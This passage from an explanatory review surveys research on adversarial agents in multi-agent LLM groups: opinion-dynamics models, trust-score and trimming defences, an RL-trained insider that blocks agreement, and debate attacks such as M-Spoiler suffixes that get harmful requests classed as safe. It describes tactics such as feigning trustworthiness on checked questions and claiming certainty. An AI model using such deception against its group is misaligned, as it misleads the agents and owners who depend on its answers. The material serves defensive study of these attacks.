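A belief and a share of changed answers are different quantities, so only their order can be compared, and it agrees with the theory. Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. In fully connected groups, the adversary changed between 16 and 97 percent of answers from Gemini 3 Flash, depending on the task and the honest agents' instructions, but at most 28 percent from GPT-5 mini. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, changed at least 61 percent of its answers.

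To test the equation, Abedini and colleagues chose the values of γ, α and w that brought the beliefs it predicted as close as possible to the reported ones. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for an equation that does no better than always predicting the average belief. Over all ten rounds, R² ranged from 0.85 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. When they fitted the equation only up to round 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, R² was between 0.77 and 0.97.

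### Three protections and what they cost

The formula k/(γ + k) shows what a designer can change. Adding honest agents lowers w, making them more stubborn raises γ or α, and teaching them to distrust the adversary lowers w directly.

Going from four agents to eight generally reduced attack success in the experiments, though the reduction was smallest when the adversary was at the hub. More agents require more computation, since each one has to read and write messages in every round. The benefit depends on the honest agents dividing their attention evenly. If an adversary is persuasive enough to keep a quarter of everyone's attention, the illustrative group settles at 0.53 whether it has five members or five hundred.

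On average, attacks were less successful when honest agents were less agreeable. Averaged over models and tasks in the published results, attack success at the hub was 0.80 when honest agents were instructed to be highly agreeable and 0.51 when they were instructed to be moderately agreeable. In fully connected groups, it fell from 0.38 to 0.27. Making honest agents more persuasive also reduced attack success, because they competed with the adversary for attention. These instructions had little effect on Ministral-3-14B, which did not reliably follow them.

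An anchor can also protect a group that has no adversary. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each agent an explicit numerical belief, updated by a Friedkin-Johnsen-type formula. In groups without an anchor, small distortions in the models' messages built up into a confident wrong consensus. Anchored groups using the same models moved much less.

But stubborn agents resist good arguments too. In the illustrative group of five, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces b from 0.53 to 0.23. The calculation is the same if the lone agent is right and the other four are wrong. With γ at 0.3, the group then moves less than a quarter of the way to the truth. An honest agent who is stubborn but mistaken also has more influence over the result.

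Distrusting only the adversary avoids this drawback, but it is hard to know which agent that is. Cutting the adversary's share of attention from 0.25 to 0.05 lowers b to 0.18 and leaves the honest agents as open to one another as before.

### Trust based on known answers

Abedini and colleagues solve this by giving the system an owner who knows the answers to some of the questions.

1. Each agent answers a question alone, before the discussion starts.
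2. If the owner knows the correct answer, it compares each agent's first answer with it and sets or updates that agent's trust score, between 0 and 1.
3. During the discussion, the owner attaches the sender's score to every message.
4. The receiving agents have instructions to rank the others by trust and follow the most trusted ones, even against a majority.

The experiments tested three schedules for setting trust scores. Under the warm-up schedule, the agents first answer ten test questions, and the owner sets each agent's trust score to the square of its accuracy, so 80 percent accuracy gives 0.64. The scores then stay fixed. Under the spot-check schedule, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. The combined schedule starts with a warm-up and continues with spot checks.

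They also tested an adaptive adversary that knows which questions belong to the warm-up, answers those correctly, and then attacks. The ordinary adversary defends a false answer from the start. The table gives attack success averaged over both tasks and all three positions.

| Model | No defence, ordinary adversary | Spot checks, ordinary adversary | Warm-up, ordinary adversary | Warm-up, adaptive adversary | Combined, adaptive adversary |
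|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The warm-up reduced the ordinary adversary's success in all five models, and spot checks reduced it in four. Against the adaptive adversary, the warm-up alone was much worse than no defence, because it gave the adversary a high score and the honest agents had instructions to follow high scorers. Attacks on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in about 10 percent of cases without a defence and in 95 percent with the warm-up alone.

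The combined schedule repaired much of this damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence at all. One reason is that trust falls slowly. At each check, the owner measures the gap between the agent's current score and its result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). It adds this gap to a running average, with a weight of only 20 percent, and moves the score by 0.4 times that average. An adversary that leaves the warm-up with a score of 1 drops to 0.92 after one failed check, then to 0.78, 0.61 and 0.42. Only one question in five is checked, so the adversary keeps most of its trust for about twenty questions.

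In spot checks, the owner judges only the answer each agent gives before the discussion, so an adversary could answer correctly then, change its position in the first round, and pass every check. These experiments did not test that attack. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, an attacker that behaves well except on the few decisions it cares about. The defence also needs a central owner and a supply of questions with known answers, and an open network of independent agents may have neither.

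### Does the equation explain anything?

The equation can fit a discussion closely without capturing why the agents changed their minds. In the petFood example, the hub heard five leaves, only one of which favoured the false answer. After one round, the hub's probability for that answer rose from 0.1 to 0.8. If the hub weighted the leaves equally, the adversary would get a fifth of the weight, but the equation has to give it roughly four-fifths to match the jump. That weight reflects how well the argument worked, so nobody could have known it before hearing the argument.

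*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, found that the fitted values change from one question to the next, so values fitted on one can't simply be applied to another. An agent's influence depended mainly on how confident it was relative to the others, which suggests what w depends on. All the agents in that analysis were honest, but an adversary that always claims certainty might gain influence in the same way.

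The predictions for rounds 8 to 10 are weaker evidence than they look. Abedini and colleagues note that discussions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so predicting no change after round 7 might have been nearly as accurate. They do not compare the equation with that forecast.

Part of the averaging also came from the agents' instructions, which makes it less surprising that a weighted average describes their behavior. Highly agreeable agents were instructed to shift 70 to 80 percent of their belief towards a peer who offered any reasoning. Moderately agreeable agents were instructed to shift 30 to 40 percent, but only if the peer exposed a real flaw.

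The results contradict the equation in one respect. It implies that more agreeable honest agents are always easier to capture, but GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite whenever the adversary was not at the hub. In fully connected groups of less persuasive agents, for instance, the adversary changed 2 to 8 percent of these models' answers when they were highly agreeable and 9 to 28 percent when they were moderately agreeable. This may be because highly agreeable agents were instructed to move furthest when several peers agreed, and the honest majority agreed on the truth at the start. The equation cannot represent this effect because its weights are fixed.

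The ranking of positions is more reliable because it doesn't depend on fitted values. But almost any theory in which agents respond to what they hear would predict that the only agent everyone listens to is the most dangerous one to lose to an adversary.

### Other tests of averaging in language models

Tests without adversaries suggest that the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models both leave out an important influence, the language model's own opinion. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss debatable topics for 80 rounds. The agents usually reached consensus, and the DeGroot model correctly predicted how quickly their disagreements shrank in different networks. But it did not predict what they would agree on. When the researchers sorted final opinions into for, neutral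 and against, the DeGroot model's predictions were right 32 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Groups tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) compared the DeGroot model with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which also anchors agents to their initial opinions. It tested both on groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The Friedkin-Johnsen model did hardly better than DeGroot, and the weight on the agents' initial opinions never exceeded 0.04. Adding a pull towards one fixed opinion, which depended on the language model and the topic, reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 percent.

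These results may be compatible with the good fit that Abedini and colleagues report. In their experiments, an honest agent's initial belief is the language model's own opinion, meaning the answer it gives without input from other agents. Probine and colleagues separated the two by assigning each agent a starting opinion, and the agents returned to the model's opinion instead of the assigned one. If the two sets of results are compatible, the γ in the security experiments may largely measure how strongly a model holds to its own opinion.

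That pull would limit an adversary in the same way as γ does. If one agent in a fully connected group of five never changed its opinion, and the honest agents started at the model's own opinion, the weights that Probine and colleagues fitted for gun control imply that Gemma 3 agents would move about 19 percent of the way to the adversary's opinion. Llama 3.1 agents would move 0.3 percent of the way, because they barely responded to their neighbours. The experiments included no adversary, though, and one that argued harder than an ordinary participant might have more influence. The fitted pull could also come partly from the prompts or from how the researchers scored opinions.

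A more basic objection comes from *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026), which measured how eight small models, with up to 9 billion parameters, changed their confidence in a statement after hearing a peer's. Across 73,080 controlled measurements, 5 to 24 percent of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the peer's opinion, which no weighted average of the two opinions can produce. A pull towards the model's own view could explain some of these updates. But 4 to 38 percent of all updates landed outside the range of the two opinions and also went against the direction in which the model drifted when it heard no peer.

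Dhayalkar then simulated populations of 10,000 agents using the measured responses, and held up to a tenth of them at 95 percent confidence that a statement was true. These stubborn agents did not steer the group, moving its average by at most 0.15 in 30 rounds. Under plain averaging, with each agent meeting one random other per round and moving halfway towards it, the honest agents would have closed almost 80 percent of the gap to the stubborn ones in that time. The minority did often block consensus, and for Llama 3.1 the share of runs that reached it fell from 100 percent to zero.

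Dhayalkar's result is the strongest evidence against the idea that one unyielding agent captures a group of language models, but the simulated agents exchanged short statements of confidence, without the tailored arguments and rebuttals that made petFood convincing. Dhayalkar also found that the shape of the network explained almost none of the outcome, but did not test a lone adversary at the hub of a star-shaped network, where Abedini and colleagues found the greatest danger.

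## Language-model agents that must agree on a number

When language models discuss a quiz question, both the correct answer and the adversary influence them, and the two effects are hard to separate. The numerical consensus game avoids this problem. Each agent starts at a random number, and the group must agree on one. No number is better than any other, so honest agents have no reason to insist on a particular one, and researchers can compare their moves directly with the averaging rule.

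### How language models play

*Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) introduced the game with GPT-3.5 agents. Each agent received a number between 0 and 100. In every round it saw the others' numbers, briefly explained its reasoning and chose a new number. The instructions did not suggest a strategy, but the agents usually moved to the average of all the current numbers, sometimes leaving out their own. In 2,400 games with two to eight agents, the final number was usually close to the average of the starting numbers, and it varied less in larger groups.

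Some games failed in ways that plain averaging also predicts. Two agents that each adopted the other's number kept swapping numbers and never agreed. When Chen and colleagues told one agent to be stubborn and another to be suggestible, the stubborn one hardly moved and the suggestible one moved to its number. In a group of ten, several stubborn agents could split the group into clusters. Mistakes also spread. One agent wrongly concluded that all the others were about to move to 81, so it moved towards 81, and the others gradually followed.

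A stubborn agent can therefore steer this game without arguing for its number. Steering does no harm when any number is acceptable, so an adversary in this game does harm mainly by blocking agreement.

### Groups that fail without an adversary

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) used a stricter version with whole numbers from 0 to 50. Each agent sends everyone a number and a public justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of all the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result is valid only if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. The average of the starting numbers usually fails that test, so the agents have to choose one of them instead.

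A simple program could succeed in every game that has no adversary, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number. The language models reached a valid agreement in only 41.6 percent of 600 such games. Groups running on Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 percent and groups running on the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. Success fell from 46.6 percent in groups of four agents to 33.3 percent in groups of sixteen.

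Warning agents about adversaries, which may be the easiest defence to add, also reduced agreement in groups that had no adversaries. Qwen3-14B groups succeeded in 59.1 percent of games when the instructions said that the network might contain hostile agents. Without the warning, they succeeded in 75.4 percent and took about half as long.

### Adding one to four adversaries

Berdoz and colleagues then ran 25 games each with one, two, three and four adversaries added to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. They call the adversaries Byzantine, but each had to send the same message to everyone, so the narrower engineering term is "malicious". The adversaries could choose any number, give any justification and adapt to what had happened so far.

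Even one adversary sharply reduced the success rate, almost entirely by blocking agreement. Most failed games ran out of time, and the honest agents rarely stopped on an invalid result.

The experiments tested only adversaries instructed to prevent agreement, so they do not show that steering is difficult. The voting rule also made blocking easier. With one adversary, stopping takes six of nine votes, so the game can end even if two honest agents hesitate. With three or four adversaries, it takes eight votes. If the adversaries vote to continue, as their instructions recommend, all eight honest agents must vote to stop, and a single doubtful one can keep the game going after they have all reached the same number.

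The 3f + 1 bound requires thirteen agents to tolerate four adversaries, so the group of twelve is one agent short. The groups with one, two or three adversaries satisfy the bound, so a suitable protocol could have brought their honest agents to the same number. The honest agents in the group of twelve could also have agreed, because everyone received the same messages. After one exchange, they could all have computed the same median, although an adversary might have supplied that number.

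### An insider trained against an imitation

The adversaries in these games were ordinary language models with hostile instructions, but Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary for the task in *Persuasion from Within*. They call it an insider because it takes part as a legitimate member of the group. It receives the same messages as other members and can act only by sending messages and declaring numbers. It also knows the size of the group, the network, the rules and the honest agents' instructions, and it has records of earlier games. It can't inspect the honest agents' models or change their instructions, and it can play only a limited number of practice games against them.

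That limit is a problem for an attacker that learns by trial and error, because it needs many games. Ju and colleagues therefore trained a smaller language model to imitate the honest agents, using about 67,000 of their replies from recorded games. Given what an honest agent would see at a given point in a game, the model writes a message and chooses a next number as that agent might. Copies of this model then replaced the honest agents while the insider used reinforcement learning to find which messages and numbers kept them from agreeing. Adversarial minority influence also uses a network that predicts the actions of the attacker's teammates, but this model produces their messages as well, so the insider can learn how they respond to an argument.

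The imitation was accurate from one move to the next. It chose the same number as the recorded agent 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 71.0 percent for the real model when asked again in the same situation, because the model's answers vary. The imitation was less accurate over whole games. Without an adversary, the imitations agreed in 31.5 percent of games and the real agents in 45.8 percent, but the attack still worked on the real agents.

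In the main test, three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B started with numbers between 0 and 20 and had ten rounds to agree on one. One was told to be stubborn, one to be suggestible and one to be neutral. Every agent received messages from all the others. The table gives the percentage of games in which the three honest agents agreed, out of 1,000 games for each kind of adversary.

| Adversary | Games with agreement (%) |
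|---|---|
| None | 45.8 |
| Language model instructed to disrupt | 32.4 |
| Random number each round | 30.4 |
| Whichever end of the line is farther from the honest average | 24.4 |
| Trained choice of number, message written separately | 23.2 |
| Trained insider | 14.0 |

An adversary that picked random numbers had almost half of the insider's total effect, and one that always went to the far end had two-thirds. Both sent messages supporting their numbers, but neither had learned anything about the honest agents. The instructed language model did slightly less damage than the adversary that picked random numbers, so earlier experiments that relied on instructions alone may understate what an adversary can do.

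The insider benefited most from training that covered its message as well as its number. An adversary that had learned only which number to choose did little better than one that always chose the far end. The insider's additional effect of about 9 points suggests that its messages mattered, but the two trained adversaries also used different learning methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the messages.

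An earlier version of the project, *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), produced much weaker results. Its trained attacker chose only a number and inserted it into a fixed message. Three honest GPT-4o agents agreed in 95 percent of games without an attacker, 86 percent against an instructed language model and 83 percent against the trained attacker. With 500 games in each condition, chance could easily produce the difference between the two attackers. For one mix of personalities, two stubborn agents and a neutral one, agreement rose from 82 percent without an attacker to 96 percent with the trained one.

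The later paper's honest agents failed more than half the time even without an attacker, so the insider may work only on groups that can barely agree anyway. Ju and colleagues tested this by using the same insider, without further training, against six other models.

| Honest agents' model | No adversary (%) | Random numbers (%) | Instructed model (%) | Trained insider (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
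| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5 | 61.3 | 43.9 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6 | 53.0 | 43.2 | 26.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 92.1 | 71.5 | 56.1 | 28.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 93.6 | 73.8 | 59.4 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8 | 63.9 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94.1 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 75.3 |

Qwen2.5-32B groups almost always agreed without an insider, but the insider prevented agreement in about four games out of five, so being good at agreeing gave little protection. Gemma-3-12B groups resisted much better, and training the insider with reinforcement learning did not make it more effective against them. Ju and colleagues do not explain what makes Gemma different. All six models are open and have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

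### Group size, time and position

In plain averaging, extra honest agents slow an adversary down, and in the Friedkin-Johnsen model they also weaken it. Ju and colleagues found no such clear decline in the insider's effect when they increased the number of honest agents from four to eight. After 20 rounds, the insider had cut agreement from 56.1 to 23.0 percent among four honest agents and from 48.7 to 22.9 percent among eight. The results varied a good deal between the four sets of games at each size, so we can't tell from them whether larger groups are slightly safer.

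More time helped only a little. After 50 rounds, 62 to 66 percent of the attacked groups had still not agreed, compared with 36 to 48 percent of the groups without an adversary. The insider prevented agreement, rather than just delaying it, in many games that would otherwise have reached it.

Ju and colleagues also placed the insider at different points in six-agent networks where the other five agents were honest. In the games without an attack, a neutral honest agent took the insider's place. Each game lasted up to 20 rounds. The last column is calculated from the other two and gives the share of successful games that the insider eliminated.

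| Insider's position | No attack (%) | With insider (%) | Successes eliminated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 24.1 | 1.8 | 93 |
| Ring | 10.9 | 1.7 | 84 |
| Middle of a line | 12.9 | 2.5 | 81 |
| Fully connected group | 38.4 | 17.7 | 54 |
| End of a line | 2.6 | 4.2 | none |
| Leaf of a star | 80.4 | 88.1 | none |

Relative to how often the groups succeeded without an attack, the ring and the middle of the line were more vulnerable than the fully connected group, where the honest agents can all communicate directly. Ju and colleagues describe the effect on the ring as smaller than in the fully connected group because agreement fell by 9 percentage points instead of 21, but the ring succeeded in only 10.9 percent of games without an attack, so it could not have lost 21 points.

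The results for the hub and the leaf fit the ranking that Abedini and colleagues derived for discussions with right and wrong answers. In the leaf case, the hub was a stubborn honest agent that barely changed its number. The honest leaves moved toward that number, and the group agreed in most games with or without the insider. The same stubbornness would give an adversary control, but in an honest agent it helped the group agree, since any number was acceptable.

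### Trimming the declared numbers

The most direct defence is to filter the numbers before the models see them. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, adapted the idea behind W-MSR. For each honest agent, a program sorts the numbers from the other members, removes the f highest and f lowest, and shows the rest to the agent's language model, which then chooses the agent's next number. Unlike W-MSR as LeBlanc and colleagues defined it, the program removes these numbers regardless of the agent's own number.

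The filter was tested on 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, which exchanged whole numbers from 0 to 50 without any arguments. The agents were instructed to move towards the bulk of the others. In ten fully connected games with two adversaries, agreement was 10 percent without the filter and 100 percent with it. The filter kept agreement at or near 100 percent when the number of adversaries and the randomness of the models' replies were varied.

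The filter worked even with more adversaries than the 3f + 1 bound allows, because these adversaries were easy to filter out. They had instructions to push towards the two ends of the range, and nobody had told them about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that an adversary could evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

Even with no adversary, setting f to 6 raised agreement from 60 to 100 percent, so part of the filter's benefit did not come from blocking adversaries. At that setting, the filter removes six numbers from each end of a group of 15 and leaves at most three, all near the middle. Every agent then sees almost the same few numbers and has little to disagree about. The filter helped little in a more sparsely connected network, where unfiltered groups already agreed in most games with up to four adversaries.

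Ju and colleagues applied the filter with f set to 1. In their group of four, each honest agent is sent three numbers but sees only the middle one and its sender's message. The share of games in which the honest agents agreed under attack rose from 14.0 to only 23.3 percent, though this was the best result of the three defences they tried.

### Trusting confident agents

Confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT) gives more influence to more confident agents. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, measure confidence in two ways. An agent can state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 with its answer, or a trained classifier can estimate from the model's internal activations how likely the answer is to be right. Each agent adopts the answers of neighbours more confident than itself. The system then picks the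 answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence.

With the classifier, all seven agents in a fully connected group ended up correct on both a maths task and a safety task, even though six had started out wrong. Zheng and colleagues present this as well beyond the classical limit of one-third. The test used only ten questions per task, chosen so that strong models would do well and weak ones badly. The classifier also needs access to every agent's activations, including the adversaries'.

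The version with stated confidence gives weaker evidence than the count of faulty agents suggests. In its fully connected maths test, the agents gave the right answer 70 percent of the time before they communicated. Six of the seven agents were supposed to be Byzantine, but they must have been right at least 65 percent of the time on average, even if the one honest agent was always right. They behaved more like less capable agents than like adversaries. On the safety task, the same version ended with 30 percent of answers right.

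An adversary can also claim to be certain. Lee and colleagues, who proposed the filter described next, tested CP-WBFT with adversaries that always stated a confidence of 1. In a competition-maths test with four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 100 to 10 percent.

Ju and colleagues closed that loophole by calculating an agent's confidence from the probabilities with which its model generated the number, so the agent could not simply declare it. Each honest agent then saw only the neighbours at least as confident as itself, or the most confident neighbour if none qualified. They left out the final selection because it always returns one number, so every run would have counted as agreement whatever the agents did.

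This raised agreement without an adversary from 45.8 to 71.5 percent, and agreement against an instructed language model from 32.4 to 41.4 percent. Against the trained insider, agreement was 13.8 percent, no better than with no defence. Confidence is useful in a quiz to the extent that models are more certain when they are right. The number game has no right answer, so confidence can't indicate which number is correct, and an adversary can be quite confident in the number it proposes.

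### Judging each message independently

Lee and colleagues propose Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which agents ignore what senders claim about themselves. Each agent uses a scale from 0 to 1 to score its own answer and every answer it receives. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers from its neighbours, but only those that score below its own. It then revises its answer using the remaining answers and their scores, and repeats the process. An agent may keep its own answer if none of the others improves on it.

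Because SAC discards only the lowest-scoring answers, it can work in a sparser network than W-MSR. Lee and colleagues show that (F + 1)-robustness is enough to keep information flowing through the group after filtering. They also prove that a reliable agent with at most F unreliable neighbours keeps only answers that it scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The guarantee covers only scores, so a false answer can pass if the agent scores it highly.

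In the competition-maths test that reduced CP-WBFT to 10 percent accuracy, the honest agents using SAC ended at 93 percent. In other tests they usually kept about their starting accuracy. But the adversaries in these tests only replayed a weaker model's answers. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that SAC depends on the agents' ability to judge the messages they receive. An agent that is wrong but overconfident may discard the messages that could have corrected it.

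In the number game, a language model scores whether a move is sensible, fits its message and helps the group agree. With this version of SAC, honest agents agreed in 25.1 percent of games with no adversary, compared with 45.8 percent without SAC. Ju and colleagues do not explain the drop. One possible reason is that the method encourages agents to keep their own answer when they see nothing better, which can be sensible in a maths problem but hinders agreement when every agent has to change its number.

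The table compares agreement, in percent, under the three defences. Ju and colleagues did not run two of the combinations.

| Defence | No adversary | Random numbers | Instructed model | Trained insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 30.4 | 32.4 | 14.0 |
| Trimming (W-MSR) | not run | 66.1 | 46.9 | 23.3 |
| Confidence (CP-WBFT) | 71.5 | not run | 41.4 | 13.8 |
| Receiver's own scores (SAC) | 25.1 | 29.7 | 29.4 | 13.7 |

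With SAC, agreement was already as low as the random and instructed adversaries had made it without SAC, so adding them made no difference. The insider still cut it almost in half. Against random numbers, trimming raised agreement above the level the undefended group reached with no adversary. The filter probably helps honest agents converge, as it did in Anand and Pappas's experiments, so comparing 23.3 with 45.8 percent may understate how much damage the insider still does to a filtered group.

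The insider was trained only against undefended imitations and had no information about these filters. An insider trained against the filters might do even better, for example by learning to declare the middle number so that its messages get through.

### Why arguments weaken a guarantee about numbers

Trimming would protect this group of four if the honest agents followed a fixed numerical rule. Suppose each one moves to the midpoint between its own number and the one number it sees after trimming. If the honest agents are at 4, 7 and 11 and the adversary is at 20, the agents at 4 and 7 both see 11, and the agent at 11 sees 7. They move to 7.5, 9 and 9, which reduces the gap between the highest and lowest honest numbers from 7 to 1.5.

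The adversary can't prevent this by choosing a different number. If the honest agents' numbers are a, b and c, from lowest to highest, the lowest agent always sees a number between b and c, the middle one a number between a and c, and the highest one a number between a and b. All three midpoints therefore lie between (a + b)/2 and (b + c)/2, an interval half as long as the one from a to c. Honest agents that start 20 apart are less than one unit apart after five rounds if they don't round to whole numbers.

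A language model does not have to move to the midpoint. In the same position, three agents that adopt the number they see go to 11, 11 and 7 and still disagree. An agent may also keep its current number. The filter in these experiments controls what each agent reads but not how it chooses its next number, so the proof no longer applies. Anand and Pappas explain the failures of their unfiltered groups in the same way, since theory guarantees that a suitable update rule exists but not that a language model will follow it.

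Arguments make this gap easier to exploit. Under the averaging rule, an adversary chooses its own number but not how much weight the others give it or how far they move. By sending messages, it can try to change both. It can urge the others to wait, or give each of them a different reason to stay put, while submitting a number that looks ordinary. The results under trimming are consistent with this. Filtered groups agreed in 35.0 percent of games against the adversary that had learned only where to move, and in 23.3 percent against the insider that had also learned what to write.

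An honest agent can also pass on an adversary's argument. In one exchange that Ju and colleagues print, a neutral agent at 7 is choosing its move while the other three members are at 4, 7 and 11. The member at 11, which appears to be the adversary, suggests staying at 11 or even splitting up "to cover more ground". The other member at 7 writes that it agrees with this member and proposes holding at 7 for now. The neutral agent still proposed that everyone meet at 7. A filter that removed the highest and lowest numbers would hide the message from 11, but the neutral agent would still read the endorsement, because it came from an honest agent in the middle of the range.

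Designers can restore the guarantee by having a program calculate each agent's next number, but then the language models' discussion no longer affects the outcome. This doesn't matter in a game where the agents can settle on any number. Anand and Pappas want to extend resilient consensus to plans and structured decisions, where discussion is the reason for using language models and the proposals may have no natural order or midpoint.

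## One false participant in a debate

In the number game, any shared answer would do, but most groups of language models work on questions with a right answer, and their designers hope that discussion will help them find it. The usual arrangement is multi-agent debate. Each agent first answers the question alone. In every later round, it reads the other agents' latest answers and arguments, then keeps or changes its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the answer with the most votes becomes the group's. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced this version in 2023 and found that it improved reasoning and factual accuracy, but all their agents were honest.

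### Speaking before the vote

If four agents vote without debating and the three honest ones have the right answer, a lone adversary loses three to one. A debate gives the adversary several chances to change the other votes before the final count. It doesn't have to persuade every agent itself, because an honest agent that changes its answer then argues for the new one.

Suppose honest agents A, B and C start with the right answer, while the adversary, D, always gives the same wrong one. In each round, A gives the wrong answer if at least one of the other three gave it in the round before. B does so only if at least two did, and C only if all three did.

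| | A | B | C | D | Votes, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | right | right | right | wrong | 3–1 |
| After round 1 | wrong | right | right | wrong | 2–2 |
| After round 2 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 1–3 |
| After round 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0–4 |

D persuaded only A on its own. B would have ignored D alone but switched when both D and A disagreed with it, and C switched when all three did. If A had also needed two others to disagree with it before switching, nobody would have moved and the vote would have stayed at 3–1. Leaving D's ballot out of the count, as some experiments do, delays the wrong result by at most one round, because the honest votes still go from 3–0 to 2–1 and then to 1–2.

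An adversary's vote lowers a small group's accuracy even if the other agents ignore its arguments. Suppose each honest agent is right 70 percent of the time and the agents err independently. The majority of three honest agents is then right 78 percent of the time. If an adversary replaces one of them, both remaining agents have to be right, which happens 49 percent of the time. The loss is smaller when the agents tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one language model often do.

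### Adversaries that only follow instructions

The first experiments mixed these two effects. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) put one adversary in three-agent debates. Each debate had three rounds, and the agents answered independently in the first. The researchers gave the adversary a wrong answer, told it to convince the others, and reminded it after each round not to change its mind. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The adversary's vote counted towards the group's answer, and the group's accuracy was 10 to almost 40 percentage points lower than in debates among honest agents.

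To isolate persuasion, Amayuelas and colleagues also compared the first round with the last. The adversary votes in both, so its own vote can't explain a change between them. The table shows their results in percentage points, averaged over the four sets of questions.

| Model | Change in the group's accuracy | Change in agreement with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −24 | +36 |
| Llama 3 8B | −19 | +39 |
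| Qwen 1.5 14B | −13 | +24 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −11 | +19 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | −8 |

In four of the five models, honest agents moved towards the adversary's position during the debate. GPT-4o agents moved slightly away from it, so most of what those groups lost probably came from having one fewer reliable vote. But GPT-4o also played the adversary in its own groups, so the result may reflect weak persuasion by the adversary as much as resistance to persuasion by the honest agents.

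In one printed debate, GPT-3.5 agents were asked why programs written in C are prone to buffer overflows. Both honest agents began with the right answer, that some standard functions don't check the length of a string. After reading the adversary's case for "no storage check in the external memory", one of them called that option "more encompassing" and switched. The other kept its answer, but the adversary also had a vote, so the wrong answer won two to one.

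Agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back, even when debates ran for up to nine rounds. Increasing the number of agents from two to six raised the group's overall accuracy, as expected when each vote counts for less, but accuracy still dropped by a similar proportion from round to round. A warning that one participant might be an adversary helped most but not all of the models.

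The adversary did better when it wrote several arguments each time and a second model picked the most convincing one, a method known as best-of-N. GPT-4o groups then lost 5 points through debate on the questions about misconceptions, where they had previously gained almost 3. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, report losses of 10 to 40 percent from a single persuasive adversary, and a rise of more than 30 percent in consensus on wrong answers. They found that best-of-N and document retrieval, which designers normally use to improve a model's answers, can make a false argument more credible, even when the retrieved documents are poor. Adding agents or rounds again did not reliably protect the group.

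### An attacker that knows one member

In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker that can study only a copy of one agent and knows nothing about the rest of the group. Their method, M-Spoiler, adds a short string of characters to a request so that this agent misjudges it and then defends its mistake to the others. The agent becomes the adversary in the debate even though, unlike in the attacks described above, the attacker gives it no hostile instructions.

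A string that fools an agent on its own often fails in a group, because the agent gives way when another one contradicts it. M-Spoiler therefore rehearses the argument. It sets the known agent against a second copy with instructions to contradict it whenever it gives the answer the attacker wants. A third copy picks the most stubborn of several replies. The program then searches for the string that minimises

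(L₁ + 0.6 L₂) / 1.6

where L₁ and L₂ measure how unlikely the agent is to give the attacker's answer in the first and second rounds. The first round gets more weight because it tends to set the course of the conversation.

In the main test, pairs of agents had to classify 48 harmful requests as harmful or safe, and the attack succeeded if both agreed on "safe". The known agent was Qwen2-7B. Optimising the string with the rehearsal, rather than without it, raised the success rate from 73 to 97 percent when the partner was Llama 3 8B, from 26 to 58 percent with Llama 2, and only from 7 to 8 percent with Vicuna. The attacker doesn't know which model the partner is, so it can't predict which of these results it will get.

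The attack succeeded less often as the group grew, in tests with up to 100 honest agents. The manipulated agent repeats a position that it would have held against one opponent, but it wasn't trained to persuade a group. Liu and colleagues also note that people easily recognise its arguments as unconvincing. A filter that rejects improbable text blocked the garbled strings that the basic method produces, but not the more natural wording of a variant. Asking each agent to check its answer before the debate gave partial protection.

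### An insider that learns to persuade

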